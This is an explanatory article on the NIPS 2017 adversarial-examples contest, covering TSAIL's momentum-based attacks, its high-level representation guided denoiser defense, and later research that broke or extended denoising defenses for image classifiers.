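Momentum clearly helped in both cases. But Huang, toshi_k and Preferred Networks also attacked several networks at once in the contest, so they already had the larger of these two gains. That may partly explain why the leading non-targeted scores were so close.

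### Success against adversarially trained networks

The harder test was transfer to the three ensemble-trained networks. Dong and colleagues held out each of these networks in turn and ran a 20-step attack on the other six of their seven classifiers. The figures are success rates, in percent, on the held-out network.

| Hold-out model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, three-model ensemble training | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
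| Inception v3, four-model ensemble training | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

Momentum at least doubled I-FGSM's success in each case. Ensemble training was supposed to protect against this kind of attack, so it was a serious result that the networks failed on 23 to 40% of the images they had labeled correctly. When the team limited the perturbation's L2 norm instead of the change to each pixel, the momentum attack fooled the same networks 56 to 67% of the time. The contest did not allow such perturbations, because they can change some pixels by more than 16.

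A real attacker might succeed less often than these figures suggest. Whenever the team held out one ensemble-trained network as the target, the other two remained among the surrogates. Two of the three are versions of Inception v3 that differ mainly in how many networks supplied their training examples. The attack was therefore fitted to networks very similar to its target, and a defender with a privately trained network might have been safer.

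Huang's attack also fooled these networks, without using momentum. In his own tests at the same budget, it did better than the momentum attack against the two hardened Inception v3 networks, by 25 and 18 points. The comparison is rough because he used different surrogates. He also required only that the ordinary Inception v3 label each image correctly, so his figures may include errors that the attack did not cause. Still, the gaps are large and consistent with the contest's worst-case scores.

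In the first version of its paper, the team claimed that MI-FGSM eliminates the trade-off between an attack's strength on the surrogate model and its transfer to other models. In the published version, the team claimed only that momentum helps alleviate the trade-off, which better fits the results on hardened networks.

### The non-targeted entry

TSAIL's program for the non-targeted track ran MI-FGSM with 10 steps and μ = 1 on a weighted average of the logits of eight public networks. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet. Three were the ensemble-trained networks, and the last was an Inception v3 with ordinary adversarial training. The first seven each had a weight of 1/7.25, or about 14%, and the last had a quarter of that.

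The CVPR paper names ResNet-152 as one of the entry's models, while the contest report names ResNet v2-101, a shallower network of the same family. In the description of their public code repository, *Non Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Dong, Liao and colleagues mention eight models, many of them adversarially trained, but do not list them. The 101-layer network is more likely, because the experiments in the first version of the momentum paper, published just after the contest, used the same eight networks as the contest report. The team seems to have switched to ResNet-152 for its later experiments, and the CVPR paper may have carried the new name over to the entry. Since only one network of the eight is in question, the difference probably had little effect on the score.

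The choice of surrogates mattered more. Many defenders had built on the public hardened networks, so TSAIL's attack had white-box access to the classifiers inside many of the defenses, but not to any filters or denoisers in front of them.

In the first paper's experiments, which used the same eight surrogates with equal weights and a budget of 16, eight steps of MI-FGSM made each network mislabel at least 96.8% of the images. Anyone who submitted one of those networks without further protection could expect it to mislabel nearly every image at the largest budget. The average score of 78.2% thus combines near-certain success on the surrogates with ordinary transfer to defenses that differed from them in some way.

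### The targeted entry

For the targeted track, TSAIL changed the update rule. The attack now lowers the loss for the chosen label, so it subtracts each step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})}{\mathrm{std}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})\big)}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1})\big)\Big)$$

The first formula divides the gradient by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its entries spread around their average. The second rounds each entry of the running sum to the nearest whole number and limits the result to between −2 and 2. The outer Clip keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1, and α is the basic step size.

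A pixel can therefore stay where it is or move up or down by one or two units. If its entry in the running sum is 0.3, the attack leaves it alone. An entry of −0.8 moves it up by one unit, and an entry of 1.7 or 5.2 moves it down by two. The sign function would have moved all four pixels by the same distance. TSAIL made the change because five possible moves give the attack a larger space to search. The rule also moves pixels with a strong, persistent gradient faster and leaves those with a gradient close to zero unchanged.

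The team could not keep the L1 norm here because of the rounding. A contest image has 268,203 values. If their absolute values add up to 1, they average about 0.000004, and nearly all of them would round to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation instead makes a typical entry around 1 in size, so many entries round to nonzero values.

The program chose between two sets of surrogates according to the budget.

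| Budget | Networks and weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Inception v3 (1/3), ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (2/3) | 40 |
| 8 or more | Inception v3 (4/11), ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (4/11), and three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 (1/11 each) | 20 |

In the contest, the two-network version ran only on the batches with a budget of 4. A small budget makes it hard to produce the same label on several networks at once, which is probably why the team concentrated on two of them and took more steps. FatFingers had found that targeted attacks need many more steps to succeed against adversarially trained networks than against ordinary ones. All versions of TSAIL's attacks used a similar amount of computation, with 80 gradient computations per image for the non-targeted entry and the small targeted ensemble, and 100 for the larger targeted ensemble.

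### Why the targeted entry did not rely on transfer

These choices follow from TSAIL's decision to target widely used public networks instead of relying on transfer. The team gave the largest weights to Inception v3 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, which most of the top defenses used.

FatFingers had also seen almost no transfer of targeted attacks, and Huang concluded that his own did not transfer well. Because three teams found this with separately written programs, the finding is more reliable than any one team's result, at least for the methods and budgets of 2017.

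A later experiment by Dong and colleagues found some targeted transfer, but only with a budget of 48, three times the contest's maximum. They attacked six networks for 20 steps and tested the resulting images on the seventh. When the seventh was an ordinary model, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label 11.4 to 17.6% of the time, compared with 3.3 to 9.0% for I-FGSM. When it was an ensemble-trained model, MI-FGSM succeeded less than 1% of the time, although it still succeeded almost every time on the six networks it attacked directly. The gain from momentum would therefore have been too small to be useful against the contest's defenses.

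In *Targeted Adversarial Attack*, the repository for this entry, Dong, Liao and colleagues suggested that targeted attacks transfer poorly because there are so many categories. A targeted attack has to reach one particular category out of 1,000, and the boundary between two given categories may differ between networks. This explanation is plausible, but the team offered it as an opinion and did not test it. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* later attributed part of the problem to momentum itself, because successive steps can become too similar as the gradient shrinks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) argued that the usual tests of targeted transfer were too easy for a proper comparison of attacks.

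## The denoiser: how it works and what the team's experiments found

TSAIL's winning defense grew out of a simpler one that failed. The team trained a separate network, a denoiser, to remove adversarial noise from images before they reached the classifier. The first version learned to bring every pixel as close as possible to its original value. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, the team reports that this pixel-guided denoiser cut the average pixel error at a perturbation budget of 16 by about 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164. But the classifier, Inception v3, labeled only 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The attack was oblivious to the denoiser, since the team computed it on undefended networks, including Inception v3.

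For the high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, the team kept the network but trained it to restore the classifier's internal responses to the image instead of the image's pixels.

### Error amplification

Gu and Rigazio had already used denoising as a defense in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it from the compressed version, removed much of the adversarial noise from handwritten digits. TSAIL tried an autoencoder on photographs and compared it with a U-net, whose extra connections preserve fine detail. The team trained both to minimize pixel error alone. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy in percent and the remaining pixel error.

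| Denoiser | Clean images | Oblivious attack, ε = 4 | Oblivious attack, ε = 16 | Pixel error, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 0.0437 |
| Autoencoder | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 0.0360 |
| U-net | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.0164 |

Pixel error was a poor measure of how well a denoiser would protect the classifier. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net, but the classifier was far more accurate under attack with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's pixel error was about 0.036 on both clean and attacked images, so most of it was probably lost image detail rather than surviving adversarial noise. That loss of detail also lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points.

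To find out why, the team measured how much a perturbation disturbs each layer of the classifier:

$$E_l = \frac{|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)|}{|f_l(x)|}$$

Here *f*ₗ(*x*) is the response of layer *l* to the clean image *x*, and *x*ₚ is the perturbed image. The team compared attacked images, attacked images after pixel denoising, and images with random noise. The denoised images had much less pixel-level noise than the attacked ones, but the remaining noise grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, the disturbance was nearly as large as it was without denoising, and much larger than the disturbance from random noise. The team called this the error amplification effect. They measured it on only 30 images, all perturbed by one attack, which they chose because it produced an especially large mismatch between pixel error and accuracy.

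A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of two pixel values by 10 and adding the results. An attacker who adds 4 to both pixels raises the score by 80. One denoiser removes three quarters of this noise, leaving (1, 1), which still raises the score by 20. Another leaves more noise, (3, −3), but its effects on the score cancel out, so the score returns to its original value.

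| Remaining noise | Pixel error | Score error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20 |
| (3, −3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 × 3 − 10 × 3 = 0 |

Training on pixel error favors the first denoiser, although only the second restores the correct score. The noise (1, 1) is a weaker copy of the original attack and still pushes both pixels in the direction that raises the score. Across all the pixels of a photograph, the sum of these pushes can stay large even after a denoiser has removed most of the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights in this way, so most of its effects cancel.

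Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, later found similar behavior without using a denoiser. They computed one-step adversarial examples on ResNet-152 with a perturbation budget of 8. Because they knew each perturbation exactly, they could delete randomly chosen parts of it. Deleting half of the perturbation hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. Deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

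### The network

HGD uses the same U-net as the pixel-guided denoiser, a design that TSAIL borrowed from medical imaging. The first half has five blocks of convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Each block after the first halves the image's width and height, so later layers respond to larger areas of the picture. The second half has four blocks, each of which enlarges its input and combines it with the output of the first-half block of the same size. These shortcuts carry fine detail past the narrow middle of the network, where an autoencoder loses it. The network has 26 convolutional layers.

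The U-net does not produce a picture directly. It estimates the adversarial noise, and the defense subtracts this estimate from the input:

$$\hat{x} = x^{*} - d\hat{x}$$

Here *x*\* is the attacked image, *dx̂* the estimated noise and *x̂* the denoised image. The team considered estimating the noise easier than rebuilding the whole image. If the estimate is zero, for instance, the image passes through unchanged.

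The team also argued for a separate denoiser because adversarial training requires one network to learn both to recognize objects and to resist perturbations, which the team considered harder than learning either alone. With a denoiser, the classifier keeps its existing weights.

### The loss and its three variants

To train HGD, the team ran the clean image and the denoised image through the same classifier and took the L1 norm of the difference between the responses at a chosen layer *l*:

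$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Training backpropagates this loss through the classifier into the denoiser but changes only the denoiser's weights. In the toy example, the loss would be 20 for the noise (1, 1) and 0 for (3, −3).

The team tried three sources of guidance:

- The feature-guided denoiser compares responses at the classifier's last convolutional layer, just before the classifier averages them and computes its scores. This layer has many values, so it gives the denoiser detailed guidance.
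- The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits, which give less detail but determine the label directly.
- The class-label-guided denoiser does not use the formula above. It minimizes the ordinary classification loss on the denoised image and therefore needs the true label. The other two need only pairs of clean and attacked images.

Later researchers adopted both the team's explanation of the problem and its solution. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) repeats the error amplification argument and builds on HGD's loss. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) describes a small U-net trained with both a pixel loss and a loss on a model's internal features.

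### What the tests measured

The team built its training set from 30,000 clean ImageNet pictures, 30 for each category, and attacked each picture in seven ways. Four were one-step attacks, one each on Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet, and one on all three together. The other three were iterative attacks on all three networks together, with two, four and eight steps. This produced 210,000 adversarial images, with the maximum perturbation chosen at random between 1 and 16. The denoisers had to protect the Inception v3 classifier.

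The test images came from another 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The first test used two of the seven training attacks: the one-step attack on Inception v3 and the four-step attack on the three networks. The second used one-step and four-step attacks on Inception v4, a hold-out model. Both tests used budgets of 4 and 16.

The team labeled the first test "white-box", but conceded in a footnote that the right term was "oblivious", meaning that the attacker is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, considered this the weakest of three kinds of attacker, one that any defense should withstand easily.

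An attacker who knew about HGD could treat the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and compute gradients through both. Gu and Rigazio had already found that such a combination was easier to fool than the classifier alone. Athalye and Carlini later attacked HGD this way in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) and reduced its accuracy to zero. In their contest report, Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that denoising defenses fail against attackers who know about them, but cite TSAIL's victory as evidence that such defenses can work in the black-box case.

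The attack in the team's black-box test also took no account of a denoiser, although it used an unfamiliar network to compute the images. All of the team's results therefore describe attackers who ignore the defense, as was roughly the case in the contest.

### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy in percent. The row for ensemble adversarial training shows a version of Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial examples.

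| Defense | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| HGD, feature-guided | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| HGD, logit-guided | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
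| HGD, class-label-guided | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

With the same U-net and training images, changing the loss raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% under the oblivious attack at a budget of 16. HGD also helped much more against the black-box attack than the pixel-guided denoiser did. The logit-guided version beat ensemble adversarial training by 11.2 points under the oblivious attack and 10.2 under the black-box attack, and was only 0.7 points less accurate on clean images.

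The class-label-guided version did best under the oblivious attacks but worst of the three on clean images. At a budget of 4, it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its training rewarded correct labels only on attacked images, so it may have learned to exploit traces of those particular attacks. The team chose the logit-guided version as its default because it balanced accuracy on clean and attacked images well.

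HGD also took little compute to train. It used 30,000 clean pictures and at most 30 passes through the data, while ensemble adversarial training used about 200 passes through the full ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million pictures. (The paper gives the size of the full set as 120,000, apparently by mistake.) However, HGD needs an already trained classifier, and the comparison doesn't include the compute used to train it.

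The denoiser's advantage over ensemble adversarial training depended heavily on the attack. The supplement to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* lists results for each attack and adds a harder black-box test that uses adversarial images computed on five networks at once. These are the percentage accuracies at a budget of 16.

| Black-box attack | No defense | Ensemble adversarial training | HGD, logit-guided |
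|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Inception v4 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 74.0 |
| Four steps, Inception v4 | 34.7 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| One step, five networks | 33.6 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| Eight steps, five networks | 22.8 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

In the five-network test, HGD led the ensemble-trained defense by 17 to 20 points against the one-step attacks, but by only 3.8 points against the four-step attack and 0.1 against the eight-step attack. Of these, the eight-step attack was the closest to what the leading teams submitted in the contest. The team wrote that HGD still won "by a large margin" in this test, but that is true only of the one-step attacks. One of the five networks was also ensemble-trained, which may have made the test harder for the ensemble-trained defense.

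The team also put a logit-guided denoiser in front of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 to see whether the two defenses complemented each other, and recomputed the oblivious attacks on this network. At a budget of 16, the denoiser raised accuracy from 61.7% to 72.5% under the oblivious attack and from 62.0% to 72.1% under the black-box attack. A denoiser in front of the ordinary network had already reached 72.2% under the black-box attack, so combining the defenses added little there.

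### Other classifiers and unseen categories

HGD learns from one classifier's responses, so it might have protected only that classifier. To test this, the team put the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, without retraining. Accuracy is in percent.

| Protection for the ResNet | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
| Denoiser trained with Inception v3 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
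| Denoiser trained with the ResNet | 78.4 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

On the ResNet, the denoiser trained for Inception v3 came within two points of the one trained for the ResNet itself. It had evidently learned something about the perturbations as well as how to correct Inception v3. This fits the way adversarial examples transfer between networks, because if a perturbation harms several networks, a single denoiser can learn to counter it for all of them. Someone with several classifiers might therefore need to train only one denoiser.

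In another experiment, the team trained a denoiser on pictures from 750 ImageNet categories and tested it on the other 250. At a budget of 16, accuracy was 65.7% under the oblivious attack and 72.2% under the black-box attack, compared with 69.2% and 72.2% in the main experiment, which covered every category. The classifier, Inception v3, had learned all 1,000 categories, so the 250 were new only to the denoiser. The denoiser can therefore clean images of unfamiliar objects, provided that the classifier can recognize them.

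### Noisier images, more accurate labels

HGD made the classifier more accurate even though it increased the pixel noise. The team found that the denoised images differed more from the originals than the attacked images did.

The team investigated this by plotting the noise that each denoiser removed against the noise that the attack had added. A perfect denoiser would give a straight line with a slope of 1. The pixel-guided denoiser's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of the adversarial noise, as in the (1, 1) case of the toy example. HGD's slope was above 1, so it tended to overcorrect, and its estimates for individual pixels varied widely. This can happen because the loss does not penalize pixel errors, however large, if their effects on the classifier's responses cancel out.

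So the pixel-guided denoiser might have failed only because its corrections were too small. The team therefore doubled every correction, which brought the slope close to 1. Under the oblivious attack at a budget of 16, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, about two thirds of the way to the logit-guided HGD's 69.2%. At a budget of 4, it rose from 20.0% to 40.7%, well short of HGD's 75.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.3% to 73.7%.

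Much of the gap between the two denoisers at the largest budget thus came from the size of the corrections, which a developer could have changed without a new loss function. The rest of the gap is better evidence that guidance by the classifier helped. HGD learned both how much to correct and which pixel errors had little effect on the classifier, and it lost less accuracy on clean images than the doubled version did.

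### The contest entry

For the contest, the team trained a separate feature-guided denoiser for each of four classifiers: the ensemble-trained Inception v3, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101. The program averaged the four sets of logits and returned the label with the highest average.

The denoiser's training images came from 14 procedures, all limited to changing each pixel value by at most 16. One left the images clean, and another randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 16. The other 12 were one-step and iterative attacks, most of them on seven or eight public networks at once. Some took smaller steps as they went on. Three were adaptive, trying a weak attack first and moving to a stronger one only if the weak one had not fooled every network.

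The eight networks match the surrogates the contest report lists for TSAIL's own non-targeted attack. So the team was training its defense against the public networks it expected rival attackers to use, and many did use them. Neither the 14 procedures nor the team's published tests of HGD included momentum, although the team entered a momentum-based attack, MI-FGSM, in the same contest.

The contest report gives the number of original pictures as 20,000, while the main text of the paper gives 30,000. The two figures appear to describe different training runs. According to the supplement, the contest denoisers used 15,000 pictures for training and 5,000 for validation. The 30,000 pictures were for the paper's other experiments. Both runs produced 210,000 training images, because the team applied 14 procedures to 15,000 pictures for the contest and seven to 30,000 for the other experiments.

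The supplement also helps separate the effect of the denoisers from that of averaging several classifiers. The team tested the ordinary and the ensemble-trained Inception v3 together under the black-box attack at a budget of 16. Averaging their logits gave an accuracy of 56.6% without denoisers and 75.7% with a logit-guided denoiser for each network. The better of the two protected networks scored 73.8% alone. The denoisers therefore added about 19 points to the average's accuracy, while averaging added about two points to that of the better protected network. Averaging could account for a good part of TSAIL's three-point lead in the contest.

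The team published the entry's code and trained weights in *Guided-Denoise*, a public TSAIL repository that also contains the attack programs and separate training scripts for the pixel-guided and classifier-guided denoisers. Anyone could then compute gradients through the denoiser, which attackers could not do during the contest.

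## Outside tests of the denoiser by attackers who knew about it

Two groups of outside researchers attacked HGD in early 2018 with full knowledge of the denoiser, and both reduced its accuracy to zero.

The first group worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) examined five defenses in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They measured each defense's accuracy under an attack like those in its original evaluation, and again under a second attack on the complete system. CIFAR-10, in the table, is a collection of very small pictures in ten categories.

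| Defense | Images | Budget | Original type of attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (contest runner-up) | ImageNet | 2 | 36% | about 1% |
| HGD | ImageNet | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts images toward the training data | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training with projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 47% | no further drop |

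The first attack was oblivious to HGD, as in TSAIL's own tests, and hardly reduced its accuracy. In the second attack, Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran projected gradient descent on it, which reduced accuracy to 0% at half the contest's smallest perturbation budget. Only adversarial training withstood the second attack.

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini attacked the code and trained weights that TSAIL had released. They ran projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together, with a perturbation budget of 4. Accuracy fell to 0%, and when they aimed for a particular wrong label, they got it every time.

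TSAIL had also tested HGD at a budget of 4, so Athalye and Carlini were wrong, in HGD's case, to describe their budget as stricter than those in the original paper. The results at that budget can be compared directly. The logit-guided denoiser kept accuracy at 75.2% when the attacker ignored it, but HGD's accuracy fell to zero when the attacker took it into account. The note omits the number of images and attack steps, but these details matter less for a successful attack than for a successful defense, because anyone can check that an altered image stays within the budget and gets the wrong label. Athalye and Carlini also published their code.

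### Why ordinary gradient descent was enough

If a denoiser *D* comes before the classifier *f*, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient of the loss for the whole system:

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D(x)$$

The last factor is the usual gradient, computed at the denoised image. The first describes how each pixel of the denoiser's output changes with each pixel of its input. HGD is an ordinary neural network, so standard software computes both factors automatically. TSAIL's training procedure already sent gradients back through the classifier into the denoiser, so an attacker only has to continue the calculation back to the input image.

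The toy classifier from the previous section, which multiplies two pixel values by 10 and adds the results, illustrates the effect. Its denoiser turned an attack of (+4, +4) into (3, −3), which doesn't change the score. Suppose the same denoiser turns a change of (+4, −4) into (6, 2).

| Attacker's change | Effect on score, no denoiser | Change after denoising | Effect on score, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
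| (+4, +4) | +80 | (3, −3) | 0 |
| (+4, −4) | 0 | (6, 2) | +80 |

An oblivious attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone, (10, 10), and raises both pixels, but the attack fails. If the denoiser is linear, the gradient of the whole system is (10, −10). An attacker who follows this gradient changes the pixels by (+4, −4), which would have been harmless without the denoiser. In this example, the defense changes the direction of the weakness without reducing it.

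Other defenses made the gradient harder to obtain. JPEG compression rounds values off, so it has no useful gradient. The runner-up's defense changed at random, and PixelDefend ran a long optimization that shrank gradients to almost nothing. Uesato and colleagues estimated gradients for JPEG and PixelDefend by making small random changes to an image and observing the output. For the runner-up's defense, they averaged over its random choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes another workaround, BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient for a step that has no usable one. BPDA reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%. HGD was differentiable and involved no randomness, so attacking it required none of these techniques.

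### How HGD could win the contest and still fail

Uesato and colleagues gave a name to the difference between how vulnerable a model is and how vulnerable it looks in a test. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack *g* as

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, g) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, g)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the average loss when every image carries the worst perturbation within the budget, and *L̂* is the average loss on the perturbations that *g* actually finds. Nobody can compute *L* exactly for a large network, but any successful attack gives a lower bound. Counted in accuracy, HGD's obscurity to the oblivious attack was 75 percentage points.

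The contest score of 95.3% is an average over images that 145 attack programs produced without knowing about the denoiser, while the later 0% depends on whether an attacker can find even one harmful perturbation for each image. A model can classify an image correctly under 145 particular perturbations and still misclassify it under another of the same size.

The new tests leave the contest result intact, but they show that HGD's success did not come from removing most adversarial examples within the budget. The examples were still there, and the contest's rules kept attackers from computing them. The 11.8% worst-case score had already suggested that such examples remained. Kurakin and colleagues had taken the low worst-case scores as a possible sign that an adversary able to find the right examples could still fool the models.

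Both groups describe attacks on one denoiser in front of one classifier, whereas TSAIL's contest entry averaged four such pairs. Averaging would hardly have protected the entry against the same attack, because an average of differentiable networks is also differentiable. The attacker would have needed about four times the computation.

### The dispute over which attacker matters

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, TSAIL argued that white-box attacks are less likely against practical systems, so defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable. That priority is reasonable for a company that keeps its model secret. But TSAIL also claimed greater robustness to white-box attacks in the abstract, and disclosed how weak the attackers in those tests were only in the footnote about oblivious attacks.

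Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks is not useful. Carlini had helped define such attacks only to expose especially weak defenses, and many published defenses could already withstand them. They argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it. They also disputed the meaning of "black-box". In their usage, a black-box attacker may know that a system uses HGD and lacks only its exact parameters. The contest's attackers did not even know the type of defense.

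An attacker who knows the method but not the weights falls between these two cases. Such an attacker could train a similar denoiser, place it before a public classifier and use the pair as a surrogate. HGD needs little training, which would make this easier. A denoiser trained with one classifier also protected another, so separately trained denoisers may learn similar corrections, and an attack on one might transfer to another. Athalye and Carlini did not try this on HGD. They relied on their experience that defenses that fail in the white-box case tend to fail in the black-box case too.

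HGD also did poorly in a later black-box test. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested TSAIL's winning defense against the contest's five best attacks with public code. They doubled the maximum perturbation to 32 and gave credit for an image only if the defense labeled all five altered versions correctly. TSAIL's defense scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the attacks by Preferred Networks and toshi_k. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% against all five. Both defenses had trained on perturbations of at most 16, so the larger perturbations alone do not explain the difference.

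TSAIL's defense did very well at budgets up to 16 against attackers who ignored it, but very badly against some of the same attacks at 32. Kurakin and colleagues were right that denoising could be effective in a black-box contest, but their evidence covered only that contest's conditions. Uesato and colleagues similarly credited HGD and ensemble adversarial training with progress against black-box attacks, but called much of the reported progress in white-box robustness illusory.

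The contest organizers Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote a guide to testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), with the critics Athalye and Carlini. They observed that few defenses had withstood adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. Both groups that broke HGD thanked Fangzhou Liao, the first author of the HGD paper, for discussing it with them.

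### Denoising inside an adversarially trained classifier

Cihang Xie, who had been on the runner-up team in 2017, and his colleagues denoised the classifier's internal responses, or features, instead of the image. They added four blocks to a ResNet-152, each of which smooths the features at one stage. The best version uses non-local means, which replaces each feature with a weighted average of the features at all positions in the image and can give similar ones more weight. A shortcut around each block preserves detail that the smoothing would remove.

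Xie and colleagues cited HGD for the error amplification effect but contrasted it with their own method, whose blocks denoise features instead of pixels. They also trained the whole network on adversarial images, generated for each batch by 30 steps of projected gradient descent through the blocks. Training the ResNet-152 without the blocks took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks at a budget of 16, which went through the denoising blocks.

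| Network, adversarially trained | 10-step attack | 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks added only about three points, so nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training. Still, the gain persisted under a very long attack, and blocks without any denoising operation performed worse. The attacks were targeted, with randomly chosen labels, so accuracy under non-targeted attacks would probably be lower. Adversarial training also reduced the accuracy of the network with denoising blocks on clean images, from 79.1% with ordinary training to 65.3%.

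An entry based on this method won the defense track of CAAD 2018, which also required a correct label for every attacked version of an image. It scored 50.6% against 48 unknown attacks, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

### Denoisers with a mathematical guarantee

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, placed a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, as TSAIL had done, but gave it a different task. Their method builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. If the most common label has probability *p*_A under this noise and the second most common has *p*_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below *R* can change the result:

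$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *R* is about 0.32 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. In practice the program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

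Ordinary classifiers perform poorly under heavy Gaussian noise, which makes *p*_A small and the guarantee weak. The denoiser only has to remove this noise, which the defender added, and not the attacker's perturbation. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system.

Salman and colleagues named HGD among several earlier defenses that more sophisticated attacks had soon broken. They acknowledged that their training was similar to HGD's, since in one version the classifier provides what they called "high-level guidance" to the denoiser. This version penalizes the denoiser when the classifier labels the denoised image differently from the clean one. On CIFAR-10, it gave better guarantees than training on pixel error. TSAIL's idea that the classifier should guide the denoiser was therefore useful in a setting where attackers could not exploit the denoiser's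 gradients.

The guarantees are modest. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method certified correct labels for 33% of images against changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, compared with 4% without a denoiser and 52% for a classifier trained on noisy images. An L2 norm of 0.5 is about 127 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The contest's smallest budget let attackers change every pixel value by 4, which gives an L2 norm of about 2,070, roughly 16 times as large. The certificate therefore covers only a small part of the changes that budget allowed.

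### Diffusion models as purifiers

Other defenses use generative models, which learn what natural images look like, to "purify" an image before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the attacked image to drown out the perturbation, but not so much that it erases the object, and then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise.

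Like HGD, DiffPure cleans the image before it reaches an existing classifier, but Nie and colleagues traced DiffPure to other methods, including PixelDefend, and did not mention HGD in their account of earlier purifiers. Its training also differs from HGD's, since a diffusion model learns from images without using any attack or classifier.

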